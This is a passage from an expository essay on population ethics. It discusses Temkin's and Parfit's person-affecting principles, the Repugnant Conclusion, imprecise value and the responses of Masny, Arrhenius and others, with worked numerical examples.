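Temkin defends a narrow view on which the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what other outcomes are available. Some people will exist whatever we choose, and Temkin thinks we should want them to be as well off as possible. He thinks we should ignore how well off everyone else is, except that we should avoid harming them. On his view, we harm them only if they would have been better off in some other available outcome.

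Suppose that ten billion people at well-being level 1,000 can settle one of two planets. If they choose the nearer planet and create ten billion new people there at level 800, trade between the planets will raise the original population to 1,100. If they choose the more distant planet, ten billion different people will live there at 1,100, but the original population will fall to 800. The Wide Principle implies that these outcomes are equally good. Temkin thinks many people would choose the nearer planet, because the existing people would gain and the newcomers would have good lives that could not have been better. But if the same newcomers could live on either planet, he thinks their interests should count equally and neither outcome would be better.

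Temkin's approach suggests a reply about Case Two. If only A and B are possible, A is worse, because it is worse for Tom and better for no one. If C is also possible, all three outcomes are equally good, because each is worse for one person, by twenty years, than another available outcome. So no set of options produces a circular ranking.

Parfit answered that the goodness of outcomes cannot vary in this way. It would be better if ten people's lives were saved than if five were, whether or not anyone could save them. This example may not persuade Temkin, who can agree that some rankings are fixed but deny that all are. Parfit's definition of "better" gives him a stronger reply. If we are asking what an uninvolved spectator would have reason to want, it is hard to see why her preference between A and B should change when she learns that someone could have brought about C.

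Temkin's definition of harm also makes his view vulnerable to Case Four. Tom would not exist in B, so he is not better off in any available outcome, and his fifty years of pain therefore do not count as a harm. Temkin admits that his view, as stated, is implausible in many cases, including those that raise the Non-Identity Problem, and that it needs further limits. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, argues that all of Temkin's formulations face serious problems and proposes an alternative in the same spirit.

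Parfit suggested that Temkin could instead make his claim about what we ought to do. It may be permissible to refuse to risk your life for a stranger, and admirable to do it. But if you could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to save only one. Adding an option can make an act wrong without changing how good its outcome is. Similarly, Tom might have a justified complaint if we chose A when B was the only alternative, but not if C was also possible, since every choice would then leave someone with the same complaint.

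Suppose you will adopt twins and can choose which of two pairs will exist. In the first pair, Ann would live to 71 and Beth to 50. In the second, Beth would live to 70 and Cathy to 50. Otsuka thinks you should choose the second pair, though their lives total one year less, because Beth would have a complaint if you chose the first, whereas Ann would have none if she never existed. If you could also choose a third pair, with Cathy living to 69 and Dana to 50, Otsuka would choose Ann and Beth. Choosing the second pair would then leave Cathy with a complaint almost as strong as the one Beth would have in the first, and choosing the third would not help Beth, because she would never exist. Otsuka can hold these views while agreeing with Parfit that the lives of Ann and Beth are the best outcome in both cases.

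Some of these intuitions are harder to explain as judgments about acts rather than outcomes. McMahan supposes that we can either save a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, or create someone who will live to sixty. Each would gain sixty years, but almost everyone thinks it would be better to save the twenty-year-old. Parfit told McMahan in 2012 that he expected Theory X to imply this too, though not because failing to save someone is worse for that person. He suggested that a benefit does more good when it goes to a population with fewer people, since it then makes people better off on average. McMahan accepts the point but thinks it can explain very little here, because one more person barely changes the average in a world as populous as ours.

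## Weighing benefits to each person against benefits to all

Effects on average well-being hardly matter to the case for saving one life in a world of billions, but they matter far more when we compare futures with very different numbers of people. One future could be better for people because they would receive more benefits in total, or because each person would receive more. The Wide Principle does not distinguish between these two ways of being better for people.

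The distinction makes no difference when the same number of people would exist and everyone in each outcome would be equally well off, since a larger total then means a larger share for each person. In Parfit's Case Six, either many people will exist with a very high quality of life, or the same number of other people will exist with lives barely worth living. The first outcome gives people more, both in total and per person. Narrow principles provide no reason to prefer it, and Parfit thought this was a strong objection to them.

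### Eighty years for one person or forty for two

In Case Seven, either Tom and Dick will each live to forty, or Tom will live to eighty and Dick will never exist. Both outcomes contain eighty years of life, yet most people would think it better if Tom lived to eighty. Someone who holds the Two-Tier View can explain this by giving the benefit to Dick of existing slightly less weight than Tom's forty extra years. Parfit rejected this explanation because Dick's forty years would be no less good for him just because he might never have existed. He proposed instead that when the total benefit is the same, it is in one way better if it is divided equally among fewer people.

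Case Eight supports his explanation. Either one person will exist at level 100, or ten other people will exist at level 10. These levels represent the total benefits in a person's life, and at zero a life stops being worth living. Parfit warned that real differences between lives are much less precise than these numbers. Both outcomes total 100, but most people would prefer the one very good life. The Two-Tier View cannot explain this preference because nobody would exist in both outcomes, so every benefit is existential.

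To state what is better about the single life, Parfit divided the Wide Principle in two:

- **The Wide Collective Principle:** an outcome is in one way better if it would give people a greater total sum of benefits.
- **The Wide Individual Principle:** an outcome is in one way better if it would benefit each person more.

### Why Parfit had rejected the collective principle

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described both a Wide Total Principle, which ranks outcomes by the total benefits people receive, and a Wide Average Principle, which ranks them by the average benefit per person. In 2017 he recalled, not quite correctly, that he had at first considered only the collective principle.

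Total views rank outcomes by the sum of happiness or of whatever else makes life worth living. A common complaint is that they treat people as mere containers or producers of value. Parfit quoted the writer Mackay, who compared choosing which sentient beings should exist to an engineer choosing the most efficient boilers. Parfit used the Wide Total Principle to test this complaint. It doesn't apply to that principle, which counts happiness only as good for the people who have it. But like other rankings by total, the principle implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit compared the enormous population in that conclusion to a heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk but together hold more than any other collection.

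Parfit observed that it is easier to deny that more happiness makes an outcome better than to deny that benefiting people more does. Restating the total view in terms of benefits therefore made it harder to reject. He still rejected this restated view, the Wide Total Principle, because he could not believe the Repugnant Conclusion.

By 2017, Parfit thought he had been wrong to reject a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible, and wrong to discard the collective principle instead of combining it with the individual one. Combining the principles gives him a better answer to the argument, because he can now say that how much each person benefits is something good that the total leaves out.

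### The dual principle and its cases

According to the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it would together benefit people more, and in another way better if it would benefit each person more. Masny compares this to judging meals by how tasty and how healthy they are. If one meal is tastier than another and just as healthy, it is better. If it is tastier but less healthy, we have to weigh the difference in taste against the difference in healthiness.

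The table applies the principle to Parfit's main examples, where N stands for any number of people.

| Outcomes | Total benefits | Benefit to each person | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life of 80 years, or two of 40 | 80 or 80 | 80 or 40 | The one long life |
| One person at 100, or ten at 10 | 100 or 100 | 100 or 10 | The one person |
| N people at 100, or 2N at 50 | 100N or 100N | 100 or 50 | N people at 100 |
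| N people at 100, or 2N at 100 | 100N or 200N | 100 or 100 | 2N people at 100 |
| N people at 100, or 2N at 75 (Case Nine) | 100N or 150N | 100 or 75 | Left open |
| One million at 1,000, or one hundred billion at 1 (Case Ten) | 1 billion or 100 billion | 1,000 or 1 | One million at 1,000, in Parfit's judgment |

In the first four comparisons, one outcome is better in one way and no worse in the other, so the principle is enough to rank the two outcomes. In Cases Nine and Ten, the larger population would receive more in total and the smaller one would receive more per person. The principle does not specify which difference matters more.

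Parfit gave only rough guidance. He thought that much greater benefits of either kind, to each or to all, would outweigh slightly greater benefits of the other kind. This does not settle Case Nine, where both differences are moderate. In Case Ten, the larger population would receive about a hundred times as much in total, but each person in the smaller population would receive about a thousand times as much as each person in the larger one. Parfit thought the thousandfold difference did much more to make the outcome better.

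Parfit also described this choice in reverse. In Case Eleven, a hundred billion people have lives that are barely worth living, and we ask whether it would be better if there were instead a million people whose quality of life was roughly a thousand times higher. Few people would find it repugnant to answer yes. Case Ten has essentially the same outcomes, so anyone who answers yes should accept his verdict there too.

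Parfit said that he could "only start" to compare the importance of the two kinds of benefit, and he never gave a formula. Beard and Kaczmarek report that he suggested in an unpublished draft that there may be no precise rate at which one kind can make up for the other.

### Trying out some weights

To illustrate what Parfit's judgments would require, suppose we use an invented formula that scores an outcome by multiplying its total benefits by each person's level. In Case Nine, N people at 100 would score 100N times 100, or 10,000N. Twice as many people at 75 would score 150N times 75, or 11,250N, so the larger population would be better. In Case Ten, the million people would score a trillion and the hundred billion people only a hundred billion, which agrees with Parfit's judgment.

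We can give the benefit to each person less weight by multiplying the total by the square root of the level, or more weight by multiplying the total by the square of the level.

| Total multiplied by | Better in Case Nine | Better in Case Ten | Number of people at level 1 who would match one million at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2N at 75 | The hundred billion | 1 billion |
| Square root of the level | 2N at 75 | The hundred billion | About 32 billion |
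| The level | 2N at 75 | The million | 1 trillion |
| Square of the level | N at 100 | The million | 1,000 trillion |

These formulas are only illustrations, but they show that a small amount of concern for each person would not be enough to support Parfit's verdict in Case Ten. That verdict does not settle Case Nine, since the last two formulas give the same result in Case Ten but different results in Case Nine.

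Masny defends a rule that compares how many times higher each person's level is in one outcome with how many times greater the total is in the other. The outcome with the larger ratio in its favour is better. This gives the same ranking as multiplying each outcome's total by its level. In Case Nine, the larger population has 1.5 times the total and the smaller population has about 1.33 times the level, so the larger is better. If the larger population's level were 70 instead of 75, the smaller would be better.

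Masny considers calling outcomes like those in Case Nine incomparable. He rejects this because real choices are much more often like Case Nine than like Case Ten, so the principle would seldom help us. He also admits that he cannot explain why two basic kinds of value should trade off at this rate or any other.

### When some people are better off than others

Everyone within each of these outcomes has the same level of well-being. Parfit restricted his discussion to such outcomes because inequality "raises complications". One is that it becomes unclear what it means to benefit each person more.

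On the most literal reading, one outcome benefits each person more than another if everyone in the first would be better off than everyone in the second. Masny compares an outcome in which ten people are at 100 with one in which one person is at 101 and nine are at 100. Nine people in the second outcome are no better off than anyone in the first, so on this reading neither outcome benefits each person more, and they are not equal in this respect either. If that made the outcomes incomparable overall, we could not say that the second was better even if the same ten people existed in both and the only difference was that one of them gained.

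Taking the average benefit per person avoids this problem and gives a number to weigh against the total. In another paper, *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, Harney (2021) argues that the most plausible reading of the individual part includes an average. Parfit had considered something similar. Beard and Kaczmarek quote a "Total-and-Average View" from one of his drafts, though they are not sure he believed it.

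In 1984, Parfit had warned against averages. He thought most of us would agree that it is in one way bad if everyone who lives is worse off than everyone who might have lived instead. He suspected that people who appeal to averages had started with this belief and then, "rashly", changed "all" to "on average". Parfit gave several examples of where this change can lead:

- Eve and Adam have wonderful lives. It would be worse, on the average view, if a billion billion other people also lived, with lives almost as good, because they would lower the average.
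- Every nation flourishes for centuries, and the French are the best off. It would be better, on the average view, if a disease made everyone outside France sterile, even if this also made the French slightly worse off.
- A couple wonder whether having a child would make the world better. On the average view, the answer may depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

The dual principle can avoid the verdicts about Eve and Adam and about France, because it also counts the total, which would be vastly greater if the other people lived. The problem about the Egyptians is harder to avoid, as an example of Masny's shows. In it, ten people exist at level 100, and we can add either ten people at level 10 or one person at level −100, whose life would be full of suffering. Neither addition would affect the original ten. The last column multiplies the total by the average, extending the earlier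 formula to unequal lives.

| Outcome | Total | Average | Total × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| The same ten and ten more at 10 | 1,100 | 55 | 60,500 |
| The same ten and one more at −100 | 900 | About 82 | About 73,600 |

On this weighting, adding ten people whose lives are worth living makes the outcome worse, and by more than adding the person who suffers does. Arrhenius named this implication the Sadistic Conclusion. The ten people lower the average much more than the one who suffers does, because there are more of them.

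Under the same formula, adding one person to a very large population improves the outcome only if her well-being would be above roughly half the average. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, how well off the ancient Egyptians were could in principle affect whether having a child now makes things better. Multiplying the total by the square of the average would raise the threshold to two-thirds of the average. Giving the average less weight would lower the threshold, but any formula that multiplies the total by some power of the average and agrees with Parfit's verdict in Case Ten puts it above two-fifths of the average. Someone who reads the principle this way will therefore find it hard to share his verdict and also hold that extra lives worth living never make things worse.

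Averages cause similar trouble when everyone suffers. Harney objects that averaging could make it better to add people with miserable lives to a population in which everyone is even more miserable. Suppose ten people each have a wellbeing of −100, and we add ten more at −10. The total falls from −1,000 to −1,100, but the average rises from −100 to −55. Under Masny's comparison of proportions, the improvement in the average outweighs the slightly greater suffering, so adding ten people whose lives are bad for them makes the outcome better, which is very hard to believe.

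Harney also objects that the dual principle takes too little account of whether particular people are made better or worse off. In *The Dual Reason-Giving Force of Welfare*, Harney (2025) explores a view on which we have reasons both to make people well off and to make them better off than they would otherwise be. If we add these reasons together, the view can explain why it is better for Tom to live to eighty in Case Seven, since he would gain forty years. It offers no such explanation in Case Eight, where nobody would exist in both outcomes and the totals are equal.

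### Doing without an average

Masny prefers a reading that needs no average. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, we can pair each person in one with someone in the other. An outcome benefits each person more if everyone in it is at least as well off as the person they are paired with and someone is better off. When the numbers differ, an outcome benefits each person more if some people in it are better off than everyone in the other and none are worse off than anyone in the other. Many unequal outcomes cannot be compared this way, and Masny ranks those by their totals.

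This gives better answers about the original ten people. Adding ten people at level 10 raises the total and so improves the outcome, while adding the person at −100 makes it worse.

However, falling back on total benefit has odd results in larger cases. Suppose one outcome has a million people at level 1,000 and another has a hundred billion at level 2. The larger population would receive 200 times as much in total, but each person in the smaller one would receive 500 times as much, so the smaller is better under Masny's rule. If we add one person at level 1 to the smaller population, that outcome no longer benefits each person more, because she is worse off than the people at level 2. The outcomes are then ranked by total benefit, and the one with the larger population becomes better.

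Masny accepts that his principle loses some of its advantage over the total view in such cases. The difficulty seems worse than he allows, because the principle ranks these outcomes in a circle. Adding the person at level 1 makes the smaller outcome better, since it raises the total. The outcome with a hundred billion people at level 2 is better than this improved outcome, but worse than the outcome with the million people alone. Masny thought that a principle with only two considerations would avoid circular rankings, which Parfit had objected to in the Weak Narrow Principle.

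Beard and Kaczmarek suggest a version of the dual principle on which giving each person a larger benefit matters more when people are worse off. This would fit Parfit's other views about distribution, but we would still need a way to compare each person's benefits when two outcomes contain different numbers of unequal lives.

### Whether the principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit wrote that the dual principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion. This is true of the principle as he stated it, because it includes no rule for weighing the two kinds of benefit when they conflict. His verdict in Case Ten goes further, but it concerns only one population, of a hundred billion. The Repugnant Conclusion requires only that some larger population at level 1 is better than the million people at 1,000. Under each of the formulas above, such a population exists.

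Masny argues that the same is true of the best version of Parfit's principle. To make sense of Case Ten, he supposes that one outcome is better overall than another if the proportion by which it is better for each person is at least ten times the proportion by which the other is better in total. It seems natural to add the reverse, so that a large enough advantage in total can also make an outcome better overall. Suppose, then, that we compare the million people at level 1,000 with ten trillion people at level 1. The larger group would receive 10,000 times as much in total, and each person in the smaller group would receive 1,000 times as much as each person in the larger one. Since the first proportion is ten times the second, the outcome with ten trillion people would be better overall.

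Parfit did not have to accept the reverse rule. He said that much greater benefits to all would outweigh *slightly* greater benefits to each, and a thousandfold difference is not slight. Masny therefore overstates his case when he writes that the dual principle alone implies the Repugnant Conclusion. But if Parfit rejects the reverse rule, he must say what limits the importance of the total. Masny examines three ways he might do so.

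Parfit could say that benefits to each person always take priority, but then one person at level 80 would be better than a million people at 79. That contradicts his claim that slight losses to each person can be outweighed. This reply is even less believable when lives are bad. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, either ten people suffer agony for fifty years, or ten million suffer equally intense agony for fifty years minus a day. Parfit thought the vast increase in suffering clearly outweighs the one day that each person is spared.

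He could also require a larger advantage in the total, perhaps a hundredfold instead of tenfold, but this would only increase the number of people needed at level 1.

The remaining option is that no total, however large, can make up for a loss of more than a certain size to each person. Suppose the limit is a tenfold difference in level of well-being, and compare a thousand people at level 100, a million at 10 and a billion at 1. Each tenfold fall in level comes with a hundredfold rise in the total, so the outcome with a million people is better than the one with a thousand, and the outcome with a billion is better than the one with a million. But the billion are at one-hundredth of the level of the thousand, a drop beyond the limit, so the outcome with a thousand is better than the one with a billion. This ranking is circular, and Parfit believed that "better than" cannot be circular.

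Parfit had seen much of this problem in 1984, when he considered a view on which quality and quantity both always have value. He pointed out that if extra quantity can add value without limit, enough additional lives could make up for any fall in quality. The view would still imply the Repugnant Conclusion, though the population with lives barely worth living would have to be larger than on a total view. Combining the collective principle with the individual one therefore could not by itself remove the objection that had first led him to reject the collective principle.

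Masny thinks that the dual principle might instead help us accept the Repugnant Conclusion. On his preferred weighting, it would take more than a trillion people at level 1 to be better than the million at 1,000, whereas on the total view slightly more than a billion would be enough. The principle also gives weight to how good each life is, so it is less open to the complaint that it treats people as containers. This may reassure someone who mainly objected to the reasoning behind the total view. It will be less reassuring to someone who objects, as Parfit did, that a world where everyone's life is so close to the zero level seems to contain little good, since adding a thousand times as many such lives would not make any of them better.

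Parfit conceded in his last paragraph that he had not shown that accepting the dual principle lets us avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He wrote that the belief that it is always in one way better for more people to have a greater total sum of benefits might be a premise in "more complicated and forceful arguments" for that conclusion. To resist them, he appealed to a separate belief, that when people's lives would be much worse, no gain in the total could make up for the lost quality. That belief sets a limit like the one that led to Masny's circle, which Parfit avoided by denying that very different lives can be compared precisely.

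## Imprecise value and the Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit believed that no gain in the total could make up for a great loss of quality. This limit seems arbitrary without a reason, and Parfit tried to give one in "Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?" by arguing that the goodness of very different lives does not behave like a quantity.

Parfit started from what he called the Simple View, on which every life worth living has value in itself and so improves the world in one respect. People who reject the total view can still accept this view, since they may also care about equality or the quality of the best lives. But the Simple View seems to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. If each life barely worth living adds a little value, enough of them should add more than any given number of excellent lives.

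### Lives that count for little or nothing

On critical-level views, a life adds value only if it is above some critical level, which is higher than the level at which life becomes worth living. Enough people just above the critical level would still be better than fewer people with excellent lives. This conclusion is less repugnant if, as the philosopher John Broome supposes, lives at the critical level are reasonably good.

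The view has trouble with lives that are worth living but below the critical level. Suppose that life becomes worth living at zero and that the critical level is 20. On the neutral version of the view, a life at 15 adds nothing, and neither does a life at 1, so it would be no worse if a billion people were at 1 instead of 15. Parfit suggested calling this the Callous Conclusion. On the negative version, each life at 15 makes the world worse by 5, so a million of them make it worse by 5 million. A thousand people in torment at −100 are each 120 below the critical level, so together they make it worse by only 120,000. The world with the thousand tormented people would therefore be better, which is a form of Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought that name unfair, because people who accept the view would still regret the torment, but he could not see how the view could be true.

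On diminishing-value views, each extra life worth living adds some value, but less than the one before, and the total never passes some upper limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never comes to more than one. Parfit objected that nobody can plausibly say this about lives full of suffering, since more agony does not matter less because many people are already in agony. He also thought it implausible to apply the view only to good lives.

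### Better than any number

Parfit preferred to keep the claim that lives worth living have value that never diminishes and has no upper limit. He added that the existence of many people with some high quality of life is better than the existence of any number of people whose lives, though worth living, are in certain ways much less good. In this sense, the better lives are lexically better. Olympic medal tables often rank countries in a similar way, since an extra silver always improves a country's record but no number of silvers outranks a gold.

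This may seem extreme, but Parfit replied that critical-level views avoid it only by denying that modest lives have any positive value, which he thought was more extreme.

Some critics think that lexical views contradict themselves. If every drab life adds the same amount of value, the sum will eventually pass any number we assign to the excellent lives, yet on a lexical view it must stay below that number. Parfit agreed that this would be a contradiction, and concluded that we cannot represent lexical views with positions on one scale. The medal table illustrates his point, since each country has separate numbers for golds and silvers, and silvers matter only when the golds are equal. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, suggests instead that we stop calling the value of drab lives unlimited, since it can never surpass the value of the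 excellent lives.

It is harder to say where the excellent lives end. We can imagine a series of lives from the best to the drabbest, each only slightly worse than the one before. If the best are lexically better than the drabbest, it seems that some life in the series must be lexically better than the next, although the two are almost the same.

### Writers and doctors

Parfit answered this objection with an account of imprecise value. Suppose someone could become a fairly successful writer, a doctor, or a slightly more successful writer. Being the fairly successful writer might not be worse than being the doctor, and being the doctor might not be worse than being the slightly more successful writer. Yet being the fairly successful writer would clearly be worse than being the slightly more successful one, so "not worse than" is not transitive in this case.

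In Parfit's terms, the writer's life and the doctor's are imprecisely equally good. Neither is better, yet a third life could be better than one without being better than the other. If the two lives were precisely equal, any improvement to the writer's life would make it better than the doctor's, just as adding a gram to one of two equal weights makes it heavier.

Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's model helps to explain why "better than" can remain transitive. As Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) describe it in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, there can be several permissible ways to rank the same options. One career is better than another only if it comes higher on every permissible ranking. If every ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, then every ranking must put X above Z. But X is not worse than Y if at least one ranking does not put Y higher. One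 ranking may put the fairly successful writer above the doctor, and another may put the doctor above the slightly more successful writer, but no ranking puts the fairly successful writer above the slightly more successful one.

Parfit held that this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts. He illustrated it by asking whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Scientists and composers can be compared, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, but realising this would not make us wonder whether Einstein and Bach were *precisely* equal. Parfit also warned that something better in one way and not worse in others need not be better overall, because "not worse" may cover an imprecise comparison. This warning does not apply to the simplest comparisons under the dual principle, because their outcomes are exactly equal either in total or per person.

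### Small steps down

In the Continuum Argument, World A contains many people with a very high quality of life. World B contains many more people, all slightly worse off than those in A. World C contains many more again, all slightly worse off than those in B, and so on down to World Z, where a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. The argument relies on the premise that a large enough gain in numbers can outweigh any slight loss in quality. If so, each world is better than the one before it, and since "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A.

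Parfit described several versions of Z:

- In **Short-Lived Z**, people live only as long as some flowers bloom. He found this much less repugnant, because some of the best things in life would still be there.
- In **Roller-Coaster Z**, the good things are as good as in A, but people's lives also contain so much that is bad that they are barely worth living.
- In **Drab Z**, there is nothing bad and very little good. He had once suggested that the only good things might be muzak and potatoes.

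People like us could make fairly good lives even in bleak conditions, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement by composing poems or thinking about intellectual problems. Parfit therefore asked readers to imagine much simpler beings living in Drab Z, with pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun. A continuum of evolutionary ancestors connects us to such animals, and another continuum connects adults to imaginary humans who stop developing at twelve, at eleven, and so on down to birth.

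The same reasoning applies within one life. If it were always worth accepting a slightly lower quality of life to live much longer, it would be better for each of us to live for an immense time with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. Parfit thought that the best adult lives are better than any such life, however long. This comparison is some of his best evidence for lexical superiority, because the same person gains the extra quantity and loses the quality.

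Parfit answers the Continuum Argument by denying its premise. He claims that World B is not better than A, because the two are at most imprecisely equally good, and that the same is true of C and B. Since imprecise equality is not transitive, he can still say that Z is much worse than A. He suggests that the premise seems plausible because we look at one small step at a time, as people do when they ignore their own tiny contribution to global warming.

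Parfit would then have to deny that replacing a million people at level 100 with a trillion at level 99 would be an improvement, which is a serious drawback. That denial also fits poorly with his 2017 paper, where he wrote that much greater benefits to all would outweigh slightly greater benefits to each. He might reconcile the two by saying that larger numbers of people can make up for some slight losses, but not for those that involve the best things in life.

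He would then need imprecision at two or more steps to keep A above every possible Z. Suppose that numbers could make up for every drop of one level between 100 and 1 except the drop from 50 to 49. For any population at 100, some population at 50 would then be better. If the population at 100 were better than any population at 1, this population at 50 would be too. But for any population at 49, some population at 1 would be better. The population at 50 would therefore be better than every population at 49, and imprecisely equal to none of them.

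### Whether the steps reach the bottom

Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that Parfit did not need imprecision to answer the Continuum Argument, because the argument is invalid. The level can keep falling from one world to the next without ever reaching the bottom. If it drops from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, each step halves the distance to 50, but the level never reaches 50. Each of these worlds could be better than the last because it contains more people, yet none would be near level 1.

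Broome separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that for any population, there is some loss of quality slight enough that greater numbers could make up for it. This loss can shrink as the series goes on, so the series may never get below 50. The stronger claim is that there is a fixed size of loss, such as one level, that greater numbers could make up for in any population. The stronger claim leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but Broome thinks our intuitions are not sensitive enough to support it over the weaker one. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim can rank all these populations precisely. They also don't have to treat 50 as a special threshold in how good lives are, since the limit may differ for different starting populations.

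Parfit's wording fits both claims. He first states the premise in a way that allows the loss to shrink, but then says that numbers could outweigh "any slight loss". Broome's diagnosis usefully shows how much the argument depends on the word "any", but it does not answer Parfit's other arguments, which Broome sets aside. One of them gives a reason to accept a drop of one whole level, and that reason seems to apply again at the next level down.

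### Raising, adding and redistributing

In Parfit's two other arguments, we first improve some people's lives, then add people whose lives are worth living, and finally make everyone equally well off. N is any number of people.

| World | Who lives there | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| **Up Down Argument:** A | N at 100 | 100N |
| Alpha | N at 200, a million N at 1 | 1,000,200N |
| Y | Everyone in a population the size of Alpha's at 2 | 2,000,002N |
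| **Third argument:** A | N at 100 | 100N |
| Raised A Plus | N at 101, a million N at 95 | 95,000,101N |
| B | Everyone in a population the size of Raised A Plus's at 99 | 99,000,099N |

In the Up Down Argument, Alpha seems better than A, because its best-off people are twice as well off as anyone in A and the others all have lives worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, because the same number of people share a larger total of well-being equally. It follows that Y, where everyone is at level 2, is better than A. Neither premise depends on the claim that extra lives in themselves make the world better.

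Parfit accepted that Alpha is better than A. He denied that Y is better than Alpha, because moving to Y would destroy the best things in life, such as art, science, deep love and friendship. Lives at level 2 might be like those of two-year-olds who never grow up. He left open whether we might still have to choose Y over Alpha for the sake of the people in Y.

This reply is uncomfortable because only about one person in a million enjoys the best things in Alpha, and everyone else would be twice as well off in Y. The reply is easiest to accept if we think doubling a life at level 1 achieves very little. It would be harder to accept if the million N people in Alpha were in pain that Y would relieve.

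The third argument avoids any large loss of quality. Parfit labelled its premises (H), that Raised A Plus is better than A, and (I), that B is better than Raised A Plus. Together they imply that B is better than A, so a million times as many people at 99 would be better than N people at 100. We could repeat the reasoning from 99 to 98, and so on down to Z.

Parfit thought he could not defensibly reject (H), so he rejected (I). He claimed that B and Raised A Plus are only imprecisely equally good, because B is better in total and in equality but the best things in life are slightly worse there. Two consecutive sentences in the printed paper swap the labels, which can make it look as if he rejected the wrong premise. In the move to B, N people drop two levels and a million times as many rise four. Parfit admitted that denying that this is an improvement is not plausible in itself. He replied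 that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion, and he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe than this denial.

### The same good things with more suffering

Parfit first suggested, in his lecture for the Rolf Schock Prize, that worlds are less precisely comparable when they contain different numbers of people. This suggestion could not justify rejecting (I), since Raised A Plus and B contain the same number of people. By the time his paper appeared, Parfit had changed his mind and traced the imprecision to conflicts between values. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius recalls having urged him to do so. The late change "completely wrongfooted" Arrhenius, whose paper in the same issue, *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision* (2016), examined the abandoned view.

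Arrhenius allows that the new proposal might block the Continuum Argument, but he doubts that it blocks the third argument. The best things in life become slightly worse for the N people who fall from 101 to 99, but may become better for the others, who rise from 95 to 99. There would also be more of the best things in total and on average. It is then hard to find a value that counts against the change. Parfit could say that what matters is the quality of the very best lives, but that seems close to the elitism he disowned.

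Arrhenius challenges this reply by dividing the move into smaller changes. Suppose we bring one person down from 101 to 99 and a million people up from 95 to 99, and leave everyone else as they are. After N such changes, Raised A Plus becomes B. Anyone who thinks that each change makes things better must accept that B is better, and therefore (I). Arrhenius concedes that a one-for-one exchange might be imprecise. But he thinks that if we keep increasing the number of people who gain, we should eventually reach a clear improvement. He borrows Broome's word "greedy" for imprecision that would persist however many people gain.

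Another difficulty comes from Roller-Coaster Z, which Parfit mentioned and put aside. Arrhenius imagines a person who has sixty splendid years, with all the best things in life, followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. Her lifetime well-being could be only just above zero. We could go from A to Roller-Coaster Z by adding more and more suffering while keeping the best things the same. No loss of quality would create imprecision along the way, so the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion would succeed for this version of Z.

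Parfit might have accepted that result and still rejected Drab Z. Arrhenius, who credits the point to Tim Campbell, replies that Parfit could not do both. A version of Drab Z could have the same number of people as Roller-Coaster Z, with everyone's well-being still very low but slightly higher than anyone's in Roller-Coaster Z. It is hard to deny that this Drab Z is better than Roller-Coaster Z, so if Roller-Coaster Z is better than A, this Drab Z is too.

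Parfit would probably have denied the step between the two versions of Z, since Drab Z lacks the good things that he valued in addition to well-being. He would then have to say that a world in which everyone is worse off, because of terrible suffering, may be no worse if it also contains great music and deep love. Many people would find that harder to accept than what he says about Alpha and Y. He would do better to argue that adding suffering can also create imprecision, since we have no exact way to weigh agony against love. But he would then need a separate argument about Roller-Coaster Z, which he did not give.

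Hájek and Rabinowicz try to strengthen Parfit's position by explaining why it seems so hard to accept. They suggest that each world in the Continuum Argument is almost better than the one before, because nearly all permissible rankings put it higher, and that we mistake this for being better. Arrhenius and Stefánsson think this explanation is plausible but does not deal with arguments like Parfit's third. They argue that, to resist those arguments, Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to treat inequality as so bad that one population may be no worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off. There is also the practical problem that if nearly every permissible ranking favours the larger world, perhaps we ought to choose it, and a series of such choices could lead us to Z.

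### From enough lives to one

When Parfit called excellent lives lexically better, he meant that *enough* of them would be better than any number of drab ones. He did not say this of a single excellent life. Cato points out that the claim about many lives does not seem to imply the claim about one. But Jensen (2008) argues in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion* that where value is additive, the weaker kind of superiority entails the stronger.

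Suppose that a million excellent lives are better than any number of drab lives. Suppose also that some number of drab lives, say a trillion, would be better than one excellent life. We could then improve the world by replacing one of the excellent lives with a trillion drab ones, and improve it again by replacing another. After a million replacements, we would have a million trillion drab lives, which would be better than the million excellent ones. That contradicts the first assumption. So if a million excellent lives are better than any number of drab lives, no number of drab lives can be better than even one excellent life.

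This reasoning requires each replacement to be an improvement regardless of who else exists. Parfit could deny that, but doing so would sit awkwardly with his insistence that the value of extra lives never diminishes. Rejecting additive value would also be a problem for him, since Jensen argues that without it the weaker superiority is not a radical difference in value at all. On a diminishing-value view, for example, a million excellent lives might be better than any number of drab ones only because the total value of the drab lives levels off as their number grows.

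Imprecision weakens the result slightly, because one excellent life and a trillion drab ones might be imprecisely equally good, rather than the one life being better. Even so, many people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion would hesitate to say that a world with one excellent life is no worse than a world with trillions of modestly contented people.

### A minute of ecstasy

Fanciullo argues that imprecision leaves Parfit with a conclusion almost as bad as the one he wanted to avoid. The argument starts from a case Parfit accepted as precise, in which one pain is as intense as another but lasts twice as long, and so may be exactly twice as bad. Imprecision therefore requires some difference in quality.

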